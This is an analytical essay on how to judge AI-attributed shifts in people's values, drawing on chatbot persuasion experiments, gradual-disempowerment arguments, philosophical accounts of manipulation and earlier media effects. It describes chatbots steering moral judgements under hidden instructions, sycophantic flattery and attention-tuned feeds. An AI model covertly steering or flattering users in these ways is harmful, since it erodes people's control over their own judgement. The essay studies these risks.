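# Judging whether an AI-linked shift in values shows disempowerment or legitimate influence

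## What an attributed value shift is, and what it leaves undecided

An attributed value shift is the part of a measured change in a population's values that researchers have traced to its use of artificial intelligence (AI). Suppose surveys over ten years show the people of one country caring more about personal success and less about tradition, and researchers conclude after careful study that daily conversations with chatbots caused a third of the change. This result is compatible with ordinary influence, like that of teachers, novels and friends, and with disempowerment, a loss of people's control over their own judgement or the direction of their society. To choose between these readings, a judge needs to know how the change came about and to have a standard for telling fair influence from unfair.

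### Values, attitudes and beliefs

A woman who cycles to work thinks that driving the same route would produce more exhaust fumes. This is a factual belief, so it is either true or false. She likes cycling and supports a plan for a new bike lane. These are attitudes, which are views for or against one particular thing. She also cares about protecting the environment, which affects what she buys, how she votes and how she feels about flying. This concern is a value, a general and lasting standard by which a person judges many situations. *Attitudes and Values*, a review of the psychological research by Hanel, Foad and Maio (2021), uses cycling as one of its examples and notes that people who value the environment are more likely to have a positive attitude toward cycling. The review adds that values are mostly positive and matter more than attitudes to a person's idea of who they are.

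The vocabulary is not quite settled. The psychologist Milton Rokeach defined values as lasting beliefs about which ways of living are preferable, as Steinert (2023) recounts in *Psychology and Value*, so beliefs about facts often need to be called "factual beliefs". The distinction matters because factual beliefs, attitudes and values can change separately. If a chatbot convinces the cyclist that the lane will cause traffic jams and more fumes, she may turn against the lane while caring about the environment as much as before. A poll on bike lanes would pick up her change in attitude, but reporting it as a change in her values would be wrong.

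Values also compete with one another. Schwartz (2022), whose theory is the most widely used in the field, holds that people everywhere feel a conflict between openness to change and conservation, and another between self-transcendence (concern for others) and self-enhancement (one's own success and standing). When one value becomes more important to a person, opposing values tend to become less important. A value shift is therefore usually a change in how a person ranks their values. Someone who comes to value tradition less, for example, rarely stops caring about it altogether, but begins to put another value first when the two conflict.

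Much of the experimental evidence on AI's influence concerns attitudes, even in papers whose titles refer to values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager's promotion of a relative who performs badly. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to move their ratings. On acts that people had rated as serious, the chatbot argued for leniency, and the average rating fell from 7.48 to 6.98, then to 6.81 two weeks later. On acts they had rated as minor, it argued for strictness, and the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44, then to 4.67. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than a neutral one. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle of a scale when people answer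 twice, and the chatbot always pushed in that direction, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out this explanation. They found a lasting change in how people judged the acts they discussed, which does not establish whether the same people now weigh fairness or family loyalty differently in the rest of their lives. Even their views on how severely to punish the same acts changed only inconsistently.

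### What a successful attribution establishes

A sound attribution gives a shift's direction, size and cause. An experiment on values themselves shows all three on a small scale. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice for people facing real dilemmas, in three rounds, and fill in a questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory. In the middle round, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text drawn from the same three models. The researchers had told the models to help people reason but not to recommend a decision or advocate any value.

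The conversations with chatbots moved people towards personal concerns and away from social ones, mainly by making their own success and standing more important to them. The shift was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, depending on the model, or roughly 0.4 to 0.5 of a standard deviation. Because participants were randomly assigned to talk to a chatbot or not, the shift can be attributed to the conversations. By the next round, with no AI present, the difference from the control group had almost disappeared. Rahman and colleagues therefore distinguish the priorities that are active during one judgement from a person's underlying ranking of values, which normally changes over years. They found movement only in the active priorities, so their study shows how a shift can be attributed to AI, but it isn't evidence that any population has changed permanently.

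Even when the direction, size and cause of a shift are known, other questions remain, starting with how people were moved. The models chose which considerations to raise and how much attention to give each one. Participants also carried words and ideas from the chat into their own written advice, and people sometimes come to agree with what they have written. Either process could produce the same measured shift. This is a general problem in social science. In *Unpacking the Black Box of Causality*, Imai, Keele and colleagues (2011) distinguish whether one thing affects another from how it does so, and warn that the usual statistical methods for studying the "how" rely on untestable assumptions. In *Experimental Designs for Identifying Causal Mechanisms*, Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto (2013) address the criticism that even a good experiment gives an average effect without revealing the process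 behind it.

Attribution also leaves open whether people accept the change. In the dilemma study, participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose views shifted, so asking people to rate the adviser does not replace asking them about the shift itself. It is also unclear who, if anyone, steered them. Nobody had instructed the models to favour personal success, yet chatbots from three competing companies moved people in nearly the same direction. The cause might be the text the companies trained the models on or the companies' later choices. Because the control group only read, the cause might even be talking a dilemma over with any attentive partner.

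Attributing a shift to AI does not settle whether people could undo it, which matters a great deal to how serious the finding is. The quick fading of a ten-minute effect is little guide to what happens when people consult a chatbot every day. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires both a loss of meaningful influence and the lasting absence of any realistic means to restore it, and dependence on AI does not necessarily meet that standard.

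One tempting shortcut is to say that a shift is suspect whenever people did not choose it. Steinert's survey of the research tells against this. Most change in values probably happens involuntarily, as people grow older and their circumstances alter. Poles who moved to Britain came to hold values that fitted their new surroundings, and young Europeans turned towards security and tradition after the financial crisis of 2008. Hardly anyone would call the migrants victims of manipulation on that ground. (How far whole societies change their values remains in dispute: Hanel and colleagues report one argument that values sit too deep in a society for anyone to change them at that level, and a challenge to it.)

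### Why a change in culture might be a loss of power

The reason to worry about AI in particular comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that humanity could lose its influence over the economy, culture and the state simply because AI replaces human participation in all three, even without a machine revolt or a sudden leap in AI's abilities.

Kulveit and colleagues begin their argument about culture with the idea that it evolves. Beliefs, customs and values compete and spread, some because they help the people who adopt them, others because they exploit psychological weaknesses. Until now, all of them have needed humans to hold them and pass them on. Useful practices tended to spread because the communities that kept them did well, and the damage from destructive ones was limited because a community they ruined could not pass them on. People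 could also steer their culture deliberately, through schooling, criticism and the promotion of some values over others. As a result, values roughly fit human interests, though Kulveit and colleagues stress that the fit was very loose, since history includes ideologies that drove people to genocide.

AI could loosen the fit between culture and people's interests because, unlike print or television, it might eventually take over creating, choosing and passing on culture. An idea could then spread because machines reproduce it easily, whether or not it benefits people. An early example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile and sometimes hostile personality that surfaced in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models would then adopt the same personality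 after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small. Speed is a separate concern. Societies took decades to grow wary of spam and online radicalisation, and AI can devise and test new kinds of appeal much faster than that.

Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder outcome, in which human culture flourishes as never before but matters less. They compare it to the position of many Indigenous cultures in North America, which have wider audiences and stronger ties with one another than in the past but remain marginal within modern states. They write that this outcome is "not obviously bad in and of itself", but they object that people would be far less able to steer what came next.

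*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the thesis and several related accounts, finding that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the danger as potentially very important but very uncertain. It lists the objections that capable AI might help people solve the problem and that the outcome might not be a catastrophe. Judging a particular shift doesn't require settling this, because a population could have been wronged even if the forecast fails for civilisation as a whole, or not wronged even if the forecast holds.

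Kulveit and colleagues call a culture aligned to the degree that it satisfies what people want, but they concede in a footnote that culture shapes those wants as well as reflecting them. They point out that many earlier cultures would have found the modern Western idea of individual freedom as a source of human flourishing wrong or incomprehensible. If AI changes what people want and then supplies it, the resulting culture still counts as aligned under this definition.

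Kulveit and colleagues answer that one can still study how different cultural patterns affect human welfare. This works for plain harms, such as a movement that wrecks its members' health. It helps less when a population has moved from loyalty towards personal freedom, because people who disagree about those values also disagree about what makes a life go well. The researchers themselves say that many such systems have no outside reference point, and they leave open how to tell AI that usefully extends human abilities from AI that displaces human influence.

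For these reasons, a shift alone does not show whether the influence behind it was legitimate. Every value people now defend was once a departure from something. Sahoo (2026) warns in *Memetic Capture* that AI-driven drift may never feel like a loss, because it reaches people as a change in what they want. That may be so, but people who have changed their minds for good reasons do not feel a loss either.

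### Disempowerment of one person

Disempowerment can also describe an individual. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, defines it for single conversations and applies the definition to 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude. It calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are inauthentic to their own values, or their actions are out of line with those values.

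They illustrate it with someone who is deciding whether to support a local development project that would clear a forest:

- **Belief.** A conversation with an AI assistant leaves the person thinking that the site is degraded scrubland, when it is a forest with endangered species.
- **Value judgement.** The person knows what the forest is, but under pressure that they do not notice they adopt the view that economic needs should override environmental protection.
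- **Action.** The person sees the facts correctly and wants the forest protected. Short of time, they ask the AI to draft a public comment, and the draft misstates their position.

Sharma and colleagues add that, for errors of belief and of value judgement, someone whom an assistant nudged into defending a patch of scrubland would be just as disempowered, so the definition does not depend on which view of the forest is right. Changed behaviour and lost skills do not count in themselves. A sailor who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite positioning is not disempowered by that loss. Deferring to someone else's guidance, as children do with their parents, counts only if it leads to false beliefs, inauthentic value judgements or actions out of line with the person's values.

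Applying the definition to a value shift raises the footnote's problem again. The definition compares a person's judgements with their own values, but here the values themselves have changed, so the new judgement is inauthentic by the old values and sincere by the new ones. Sharma and colleagues hold that each person must discover their values for themselves. On that view, the question is whether the person discovered the new value or the AI replaced their value with its own, and only the history of the change can answer it.

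Structural disempowerment can occur without individual disempowerment, and the reverse. Sharma and colleagues note that a prisoner with little freedom may still understand the situation and act from values of their own. A whole population could likewise understand the facts and act on its own values while AI systems produced and selected nearly all of its culture, regardless of how people responded. Conversely, the person who mistook the forest for scrubland may live in a town whose council, newspaper and schools are under firm human control, and where a neighbour can correct the mistake before the vote. Many individual cases could still add up to a structural one. Sharma and colleagues suggest this could happen if teams of people and AI assistants outcompete people working alone, and what the teams produce expresses values that their human members do not hold.

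Anyone who has to pass judgement on an attributed shift therefore has to answer these questions, in roughly this order:

1. What would make the shift illegitimate: the values people ended up with, or the way they came to hold them?
2. Do the changes that earlier media brought about set a fair standard of comparison?
3. Did reasons and evidence move people, or did repetition, defaults and wording?
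4. Would human persuaders have moved them as far under the same conditions?
5. Did the developer reward the system for holding attention or for pleasing its users?
6. How often did people adopt a judgement simply because the AI had made it?
7. Do those who changed approve of the change once they know how it came about?
8. Could the change itself have produced their approval?
9. Who chose the values that the system passed on, and who answers for them?
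10. What verdict do the answers support when taken together, and can people still reverse the change?

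## Decide what would make the shift illegitimate

A judge can fault a value shift attributed to AI using an outcome test (whether the new values are better or truer than the old ones), a process test (how people came to hold them), or a power test (whether people can still steer what happens next and reverse the change if they want to). A shift can pass one test and fail another, so the judge should choose a standard before looking at the evidence, and ideally before learning which values became more common.

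### Outcome, process and power

The outcome test fits common sense. If a movement teaches its followers to drive out their neighbours, few people will care how politely its recruiters argued. The test also suits factual beliefs, which are true or false whoever holds them. If chatbots had convinced a third of a country that measles is harmless, people could object without a theory of persuasion.

The test breaks down when the values themselves are in dispute. Suppose a population has moved from family loyalty towards personal freedom. Someone who ranks loyalty first will call this a decline, and someone who ranks freedom first will call it progress. Both have applied the test correctly, but their answers only reflect the rankings they started with. The population's own values can't settle the disagreement, since they are what changed. A panel of experts wouldn't settle it either, because people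 would then disagree about which experts to choose. The panel would also have the power to decide what everyone else should value, which is much the same power that people fear AI developers may acquire.

To check whether they are relying on the outcome, judges can ask whether their verdict would change if the same systems had used the same methods to move the same people in the opposite direction, from personal freedom towards loyalty. If it would, they have been judging the values and ignoring how the systems influenced people.

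People may object to an influence even when they like where it led. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe two cases of someone who loves martinis but ought not to drink. In the first, friends parade fine martinis in front of the person, who gives in. In the second, friends who know the person worries about gaining weight post articles about the calories in alcohol where the person will see them. The person stays sober and never learns of the plan. Susser and colleagues hold that only the second group of friends manipulated the person, although the person would agree that staying sober was the better choice.

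People who disagree about loyalty and freedom can still agree that nobody should trick them into valuing either, which is an advantage of a process test. But the test isn't neutral, because it favors individual reflection, and a community that values obedience may see nothing wrong with adopting a view because an elder holds it. Anyone using the test also has to decide which methods are out of bounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) reports the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that manipulation and deception pervade human life and are often benign, with courtship as the main example. A test that condemned every departure from dispassionate argument would therefore condemn much ordinary human influence as well as the influence of chatbots.

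The power test concerns what a population can still do, not what happens in single conversations. Susser and colleagues borrow from the philosopher Joseph Raz the idea that an autonomous person is "part author" of their own life. Since everyone is influenced, autonomy means governing oneself while being influenced. Likewise, a society can take in a great deal of outside influence and still govern itself if people can debate the change, teach their children otherwise and turn to other sources. But the power test can miss wrongs that leave institutions intact, such as a campaign that tricks voters once without damaging elections, schools or newspapers. A separate difficulty is that people can keep every means of undoing a change but lose the wish to undo it.

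A sensible standard therefore uses the outcome test for factual beliefs and for harms that all sides recognise, and a process test for changes in disputed values. It uses the power test in every case, because a population that can still change course can correct a mistake made using the other two tests.

### What counts as manipulation

A process test needs an account of which methods of influence are unfair. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in the concept of manipulation, but they disagree about what manipulation is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some define it as influence that bypasses reason, some as trickery, and some as pressure that falls short of coercion, while a minority doubt that any definition covers all the cases.

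Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence. Their example is a car dealership manager who wants her staff to work late. If she argues that customers shop later in summer, or offers overtime pay, she persuades them, because she acts openly and leaves the choice to them. If she threatens them with a gun, she coerces them, but they still know what is happening. If she threatens to fire them when she has no authority to do so, she manipulates them, because she interferes with their understanding of their options. Manipulators usually exploit weaknesses in how people make decisions, such as giving too much weight to whatever comes easily to mind, and they do more damage when they target one person's particular weaknesses. Strictly, though, influence only has to be hidden to count as manipulation.

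An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. Smokers can't explain how graphic warnings on cigarette packs affect them, but they know roughly why the warnings are there. If the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print the warnings so that smokers would take up drinking, the influence would be hidden, because it would have undermined an assumption that people can normally rely on. Susser and colleagues also require that someone intend to hide the influence, since people expect accidents and natural causes to affect them in ways they do not notice.

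*Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) compares belief, desire and emotion to three levers that another person might move, each with an ideal setting. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the relevant ones. Desires should match what a person thinks they have most reason to do. Emotions should fit the situation and make important things stand out. Someone acts manipulatively when they try to move another person's levers away from these ideals. Suppose Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul, and Paul, who dislikes Mary, tries to make Peter angry with her when the situation calls only for regret. Paul is trying to produce the wrong emotion in Peter, though he hasn't manipulated anyone's beliefs.

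People disagree about which emotions are fitting and which facts are relevant, so Noggle has to say whose ideals count. He chooses those of the person exerting the influence. This makes manipulation parallel to lying, because a liar says what the liar believes to be false, even if it happens to be true. On this view, a vivid description of starving children is not manipulative if the speaker thinks sorrow is the right response. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is not manipulating anyone either, though Noggle adds that the racist may be doing something worse.

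In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk looks at why the influencer chose a method. A person manipulates someone when they aim to make that person do, think or feel something and disregard whether their method reveals reasons for it, whether or not good reasons exist. A meditation company is not manipulating users if it sends reminders because they help users see why they might want a quiet moment, but it is if it would have sent them without that benefit because they bring users back. Klenk first called this attitude "carelessness", but later preferred "indifference" in *Rethinking Manipulation*, because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care.

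Klenk's definition is broad enough to cover parents who get small children to bed by whatever works, and much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and treats manipulation as a neutral description, leaving open whether a given case is wrong. A judge who adopts this account and finds that a company manipulated people would therefore still have to decide whether it wronged them.

### Four cases

A man is deciding whether to take a job abroad or stay near his ageing parents, and four kinds of AI system might move him towards the job. An assistant, at his request, sets out the case for going, with evidence he can check. A writing aid helps him with a letter to his sister and keeps suggesting phrases such as "I have to live my own life". A flattering assistant tells him that leaning towards the job shows courage, but it would have praised him as warmly for leaning towards staying. A video feed,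 tuned to hold his attention, shows him more and more people who left home and don't regret it. If enough people used any one of these systems, it could shift a population's values from loyalty towards personal freedom.

| Case | Hidden influence | Falling short of ideals | Indifference to reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open argument | Not manipulative, unless somebody conceals its purpose | Not manipulative, unless its maker thinks the argument bad | Depends on whether the maker chose it for its reasons or only because it works |
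| Slanted writing aid | Manipulative if somebody hid the slant on purpose | Manipulative only if its maker thinks the slant misleads | Manipulative if its maker used the slant to move opinion and ignored reasons |
| Flattering assistant | Manipulative if its maker meant users to take the praise as honest | Manipulative if its maker knows the praise is undeserved and means users to believe it | Manipulative if its maker chose praise only to please |
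| Feed tuned for attention | Doubtful: users know that it selects, but not why it shows them this clip now | Rarely manipulative, since its maker seldom means to mislead | Manipulative as a way of keeping him watching |

The open argument is harder to judge than it looks. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues secretly instructed to shift people's moral ratings gave them arguments they could weigh, but they did not know that it was pushing them in a set direction. Susser and colleagues would count that concealment against it. On Klenk's account, even a sound argument can be used manipulatively. If a developer tries fifty arguments on users and keeps the one that moves the most people, using it is manipulative because soundness played no part in the choice. A friend who offers the same argument because they think it is the best reason is not manipulating anyone. Transcripts alone therefore cannot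 settle the matter, and the judge also needs to know how the developer trained and selected the system.

Most users of the writing aid reasonably assume that a suggested phrase is a guess at what they were about to say. A company that slants the suggestions on purpose exploits that assumption, much as the bribed officials exploited the one about cigarette packs. On Noggle's account, the verdict depends on the company's convictions. If its managers sincerely believe that people undervalue their freedom, they are only offering a kind of counsel, but the same slanting would be illegitimate if they did not believe it. Noggle replies that one can still criticise the sincere managers for their beliefs. That may be enough between friends and relatives, but in a dispute over a whole population's values, the judge would again have to ask whether loyalty or freedom is better.

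Flattery depends on expectation in the same way. The man can learn something from a friend's praise because the friend might have withheld it. He learns nothing from the praise of an assistant that praises every plan, though he may feel that he does. Klenk (2025), in *The Ethics of Generative AI*, argues that such systems invite people to experience their output as if it came from someone with intentions and understanding, even when they know better. If the man has seen through the praise and enjoys it anyway, Susser and colleagues would probably compare him to the martini lover, who gave in to a temptation he could plainly see.

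The accounts disagree most about the feed. Susser and colleagues consider a similar practice at Uber, whose app lined up a driver's next ride before the current one had ended. Drivers felt the pressure but could see what the app was doing, so the practice was not obviously manipulative. They are much harsher on a plan in a leaked Facebook document, reportedly to aim advertisements at teenagers who felt insecure. Few of those teenagers could have known why they were seeing that advertisement at that moment. Facebook denied targeting people this way. A video feed resembles both cases, because the man knows that it selects clips to keep him watching but can't tell which of his worries it is responding to.

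Klenk thinks it is a mistake to make so much depend on what the influenced person knows. In one of his examples, Marianne, a moderate Republican, understands how Twitter's algorithm picks posts and knows that the radicals she follows want to stir her up, but she still becomes resentful. Susser and colleagues can reply that a person who sees an influence and yields to it has either faced something irresistible, which is coercion, or acted on bad reasons. Klenk's deeper objection is that their view makes manipulation depend on whether the victim notices it. On their view, a salesman has not manipulated a buyer who sees through his trick. Governments might then prefer warning the public to restraining manipulators.

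Susser and colleagues have a partial defence, because they also speak of "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation, and a failed trick can be one of those. They still disagree with Klenk over disclosure. A label reading "this feed selects clips to keep you watching" would considerably weaken the charge of hidden influence. It would not weaken Klenk's charge, since the company would still be choosing clips without regard to reasons.

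### When nobody intended the influence

The clearest experimental case of AI shifting people's values is the dilemma study by Rahman and colleagues, in which nobody was trying to shift them. Three accounts of manipulation would not count this shift as manipulative. Susser and colleagues require an intention to hide the influence, and nobody hid anything. Noggle requires an intention to lead people astray, which was also absent. Klenk doesn't require a bad intention but does require that somebody aim at the result, which nobody did in this study.

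The attention-tuned feed raises the same problem less obviously. Its maker does have an aim, to keep the man watching, and on Klenk's account manipulates him into that. His weakened sense of duty to his parents is a by-product. Proving that a company manipulated people into watching therefore doesn't prove that it manipulated them into valuing freedom over loyalty.

Philosophers have proposed several answers to whether an algorithm can manipulate people without intending to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an algorithm that tries out different notifications and layouts and keeps whatever produces more of some target behaviour. It could end up using tricks that people would call manipulative if a human had picked them. One answer is that manipulation requires no intention, and another is that it does, so the algorithm isn't manipulating anyone. A compromise is that technology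 can manipulate in a looser sense. A further proposal blames the designers for taking too little care to keep their system from using such methods.

Klenk's other writing goes further than his definition. On a Cardiff University blog, he suggests asking whether an influence was non-accidental, which lets the university's *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* treat people, groups, recommender systems and chatbots together. In the university's *The Dark Side of Digital Influence* (2024), he warns that AI can lead well-meaning people to manipulate others without noticing, and that social influence is becoming a design choice. *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* focuses on the person affected and counts behaviour as manipulated when an injustice explains it, whether or not the technology has intentions. This would cover the feed, but only for a judge who can already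 say what justice requires, and people who disagree over values are likely to disagree over that too.

The designer's lack of care seems the most useful of these ideas for judging a shift in a population's values, because it can be checked without knowing anyone's intentions. A company that had never measured whether its assistant moves users' values might plead ignorance once, but it could hardly do so after finding a shift and releasing the next version unchanged. Its responsibility grows with what it knew or could easily have found out, even if it never wanted the result.

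Public bodies have not settled where legitimate influence ends either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, lists "influence and manipulation" with cyberattacks as risks from malicious use, and "risks to human autonomy" with effects on jobs as systemic risks. A government that floods a country with chatbots promoting its beliefs belongs under malicious use. The drift in the dilemma study involved no malicious user, so it can only belong with the systemic risks, for which there may be no one to blame. According to the report's summary, AI-written content can be as effective as human-written content in experiments. But effectiveness cannot distinguish manipulation from legitimate influence, since good teachers are effective too.

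The people who have to police such systems still need some line. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of 30 experts in Valencia in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*. They list manipulation and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the harmful behaviours for which organisations need explicit boundaries. They argue that nobody can measure compliance or assign fault without such boundaries, but say that drawing them is itself a substantial challenge.

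The philosopher Anne Barnhill argues, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that for many practical purposes it matters less to agree on a definition of manipulation than to identify the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. This is a better course for the judge than combining the accounts and calling an influence manipulative if it fails any of them. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* points out that a designer who follows one criterion, such as transparency, may come into conflict with another, such as preventing harm.

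Applied to a value shift, this means recording separate answers to four questions. Did people know that the system leaned one way? Did it exploit a weakness of theirs? Did its developer choose the method because it showed people reasons? Did the developer know about the shift, and how did it respond? Two judges who disagree about what "manipulation" means can still agree on all four answers and see where their verdicts differ.

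### Fair to each person, disempowering together

Suppose that in every conversation the assistant argues openly, shows its evidence, admits which side it is on and accepts a refusal. Some people would still worry if a handful of such assistants talked to nearly everyone. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026.

The worry depends on how influences add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each adviser leans in some direction on a value and typically moves its clients by about 2 points on a 100-point scale. If 10,000 advisers have equal numbers of clients and unrelated leanings, their effects almost cancel, and the population's average typically moves by 2 divided by the square root of 10,000, or 0.02 points. With only three such advisers, the average typically moves by 2 divided by the square root of 3, or about 1.2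 points. If the three share a leaning because their developers trained them on similar text, the average moves by the full 2 points.

In all three situations, each client has a fair conversation and changes their mind slightly. The situations differ only in the total shift across clients, and so in who or what sets its direction. Human advisers share leanings too, through churches, schools and newspapers, so the figure of 0.02 makes the past look better than it was. Rival companies' chatbots agreed with each other in the dilemma study, which is at least a hint that AI systems may share leanings.

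The argument for collective disempowerment then adds two claims. First, people who used to influence one another in many directions now shift together, in a direction set by a few companies or by accidents of training that nobody chose. Second, they lose some of the disagreement that helped them notice mistakes. The population therefore has less control over its own values, although nobody has wronged any single member. Susser and colleagues worry more about manipulation the more closely it targets one person's weaknesses, but here the danger comes from treating everyone alike.

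Good arguments can also move a whole population's views in the same direction. The evidence that smoking causes lung cancer did this almost everywhere, and the case against slavery changed the values of whole societies. Few people would say those societies lost power by being convinced. If a shift were illegitimate just because people's views moved the same way, scientific and moral progress would be illegitimate too.

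This reply defeats the simple version of the argument I have given so far, which objects to agreement itself. It is weaker against a version that asks what the agreement depends on. Doctors in rival countries, with different employers and different politics, reached the same conclusion about smoking, and it would stand if any of them were replaced. So the judge can ask what would have happened if other systems, equally skilled but with different leanings, had held the same conversations. If people would have come to hold the same values, the reasons moved them. Otherwise the choice of system did, however sound each argument was.

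Sound arguments can do this because disputes about values usually have some on both sides. An assistant could always mention what the man owes himself, and seldom what he owes his parents, without saying anything false. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even accurate nutrition labels may steer people towards choosing food by health and away from choosing it by taste, merely through the selection of what to print. The man could not detect such a pattern because he sees only his own conversation, and the pattern shows up only when somebody compares thousands of them. Conversations that each seemed fair would then be partly unfair, and Susser and colleagues would count the unfairness as hidden if somebody had meant to hide it.

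If people heard the best case on both sides and converged anyway, the reply holds and the shift itself is no ground for complaint. The power test still applies to what comes next. Applying it requires evidence from outside the conversations about whether schools, newspapers, religious bodies and families still make the case for loyalty, whether people can switch to a system with a different leaning, and whether anyone outside the companies can find out which way the current systems lean.

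## Decide whether earlier media-driven changes set the standard

Television, radio and print also changed what people valued without asking them first, and many people now accept the results or are even glad of them. Defenders of AI can use this history to make the parity argument, which holds that if a change that came through television was legitimate, a change of similar size and kind through AI is legitimate too, and critics who accept one and condemn the other are applying a double standard. Anyone who has settled on a process test and a power test still has to answer this argument, because it implies that both tests set a higher standard for AI than anyone set for television.

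The argument works only if earlier media really did change values, if people are right to accept how that happened, and if AI resembles those media in the respects that matter.

### Four precedents

Economists have measured the effects of media by finding places that a channel reached earlier than others for reasons unrelated to the behaviour being studied. La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2012), in *Soap Operas and Fertility*, did this for Brazil, where one network, Rede Globo, made nearly all the soap operas, or novelas, and most of the population watched the 8 p.m. one. In the working paper that preceded the article, La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea (2008) traced Globo's spread from four of the country's 3,659 census areas in 1970 to 3,147 in 1991. They also found that 72% of the leading female characters aged 50 or under in novelas from 1965 to 1999 had no children, and 21% had one. Brazilian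 women had far more on average, though the number fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000.

Conversable Economist's *Brazilian Soap Operas and Fertility Rates* (2012), a blog post on the article, gives the published estimates. Globo's arrival lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.5 percentage points, or 5% of the average, about the same effect as 1.6 more years of schooling. It explains about 7% of the total decline in fertility. Parents' choice of names suggests that the plots themselves mattered. Where people could receive Globo, there was a 33% chance that an area's 20 most popular names for newborns included a main character's name from that year's novelas, compared with 8.5% where they could not. A rival network that showed imported Mexican and American programmes had no significant effect on births. These findings all concern behaviour, and the census did not record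 attitudes, so any change in what women wanted is an inference.

The Indian case is more directly about attitudes, but the evidence is weaker. Robert Jensen and Emily Oster reported in 2009 that within a year of cable television reaching a village, women became less accepting of wife-beating, had a weaker preference for sons, gained more say in household decisions and had fewer children. They followed 2,700 households in 180 villages, 21 of which got cable during the survey. Iversen and Palmer-Jones (2018), in *All You Need is Cable TV?*, reproduced most of the analysis but found no effect on women without schooling, who made up 53.8% of the panel. They also found that Jensen and Oster had misdescribed one of the questions about violence. Without that question, the fall in tolerance of beatings was smaller and only marginally significant. Because so few villages got cable during the survey,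 Iversen and Palmer-Jones suspect that some of the significant results are false positives.

Fox News, a conservative American channel, began broadcasting in October 1996, and local cable companies added it at different times. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect* (2007), compared 9,256 towns and estimated that the channel raised the Republican share of the 2000 presidential vote by 0.4 to 0.7 points where it was available. This estimate measures votes rather than values, but the Republican share also rose in Senate races that Fox had barely covered, which DellaVigna and Kaplan took as a sign of a general ideological shift. Martin and Yurukoglu, in *Bias in Cable News* (2017), found that nearly 40% of the towns counted as not having Fox had in fact received it. With better data, the estimate fell to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Their own model, which used the channel's position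 in the cable line-up, gave 0.46 points for 2000, 3.59 for 2004 and 6.34 for 2008, as the audience grew and the channel moved further right.

The Rwandan radio station RTLM called for the extermination of the Tutsi minority before and during the 1994 genocide, in which between half a million and a million people died. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others. Yanagizawa-Drott (2014), in *Propaganda and Conflict*, used this difference in reception to estimate that the station caused about 51,000 people to take part in the violence, roughly 10% of all participants. Another station, which did not broadcast calls for genocide, had no such effect. The data show where people could receive RTLM, not who listened to it.

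### What separates the cases people approve of from those they condemn

Economists tend to treat the Brazilian and Indian changes as good news. La Ferrara and colleagues were interested in television as a possible tool of development policy. Opinion on Fox News mostly follows party, and almost everyone condemns RTLM. If the parity argument relies on the approved cases, it matters what people approve of in them.

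Control of the medium does not separate these cases. Members of the Hutu Power coalition founded RTLM, and once the coalition had seized the government, the station was in effect the government's voice. Globo also grew under a dictatorship's protection. La Ferrara and colleagues describe how Brazil's military government chose the network as its partner in 1965, subsidised credit for television sets and gave broadcasting licences to its political allies. Elected governments kept giving out licences in much the same way. If control decided the matter, Globo's novelas should trouble people much more than they do.

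The way RTLM and the novelas influenced people only partly separates the two cases. RTLM lied about Tutsi conspiracies and called Tutsis cockroaches. The novelas did nothing comparable, but they hardly appealed to reason either. Some of the best writers were in trouble with the military government and took jobs at Globo to oppose it by building new values into their plots. They criticised religion and machismo and celebrated individualism and women's independence. Viewers had no obvious way of knowing this, so Susser and colleagues might well count it as hidden influence. The small families, though, may have been partly a practical choice, because a novela usually revolved around four or five families and the writers had to keep the cast to a manageable size. When a researcher asked a group of women to illustrate television families and ordinary families with pictures, they showed the television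 families as small, rich and happy, and the ordinary ones as poor, larger and often unhappy. If viewers concluded from the novelas that having fewer children makes a family rich, that conclusion was doubtful.

RTLM also complicates a simple process test, because some of what it told its listeners was true and relevant to their choices. Yanagizawa-Drott notes that the broadcasts made clear that the government would not punish people for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and some listeners may have acted rationally on that information. A judge who asked only whether people had responded to accurate information would have to accept that part of the broadcasts as legitimate. This is one reason to keep the outcome test for harms that all sides recognise.

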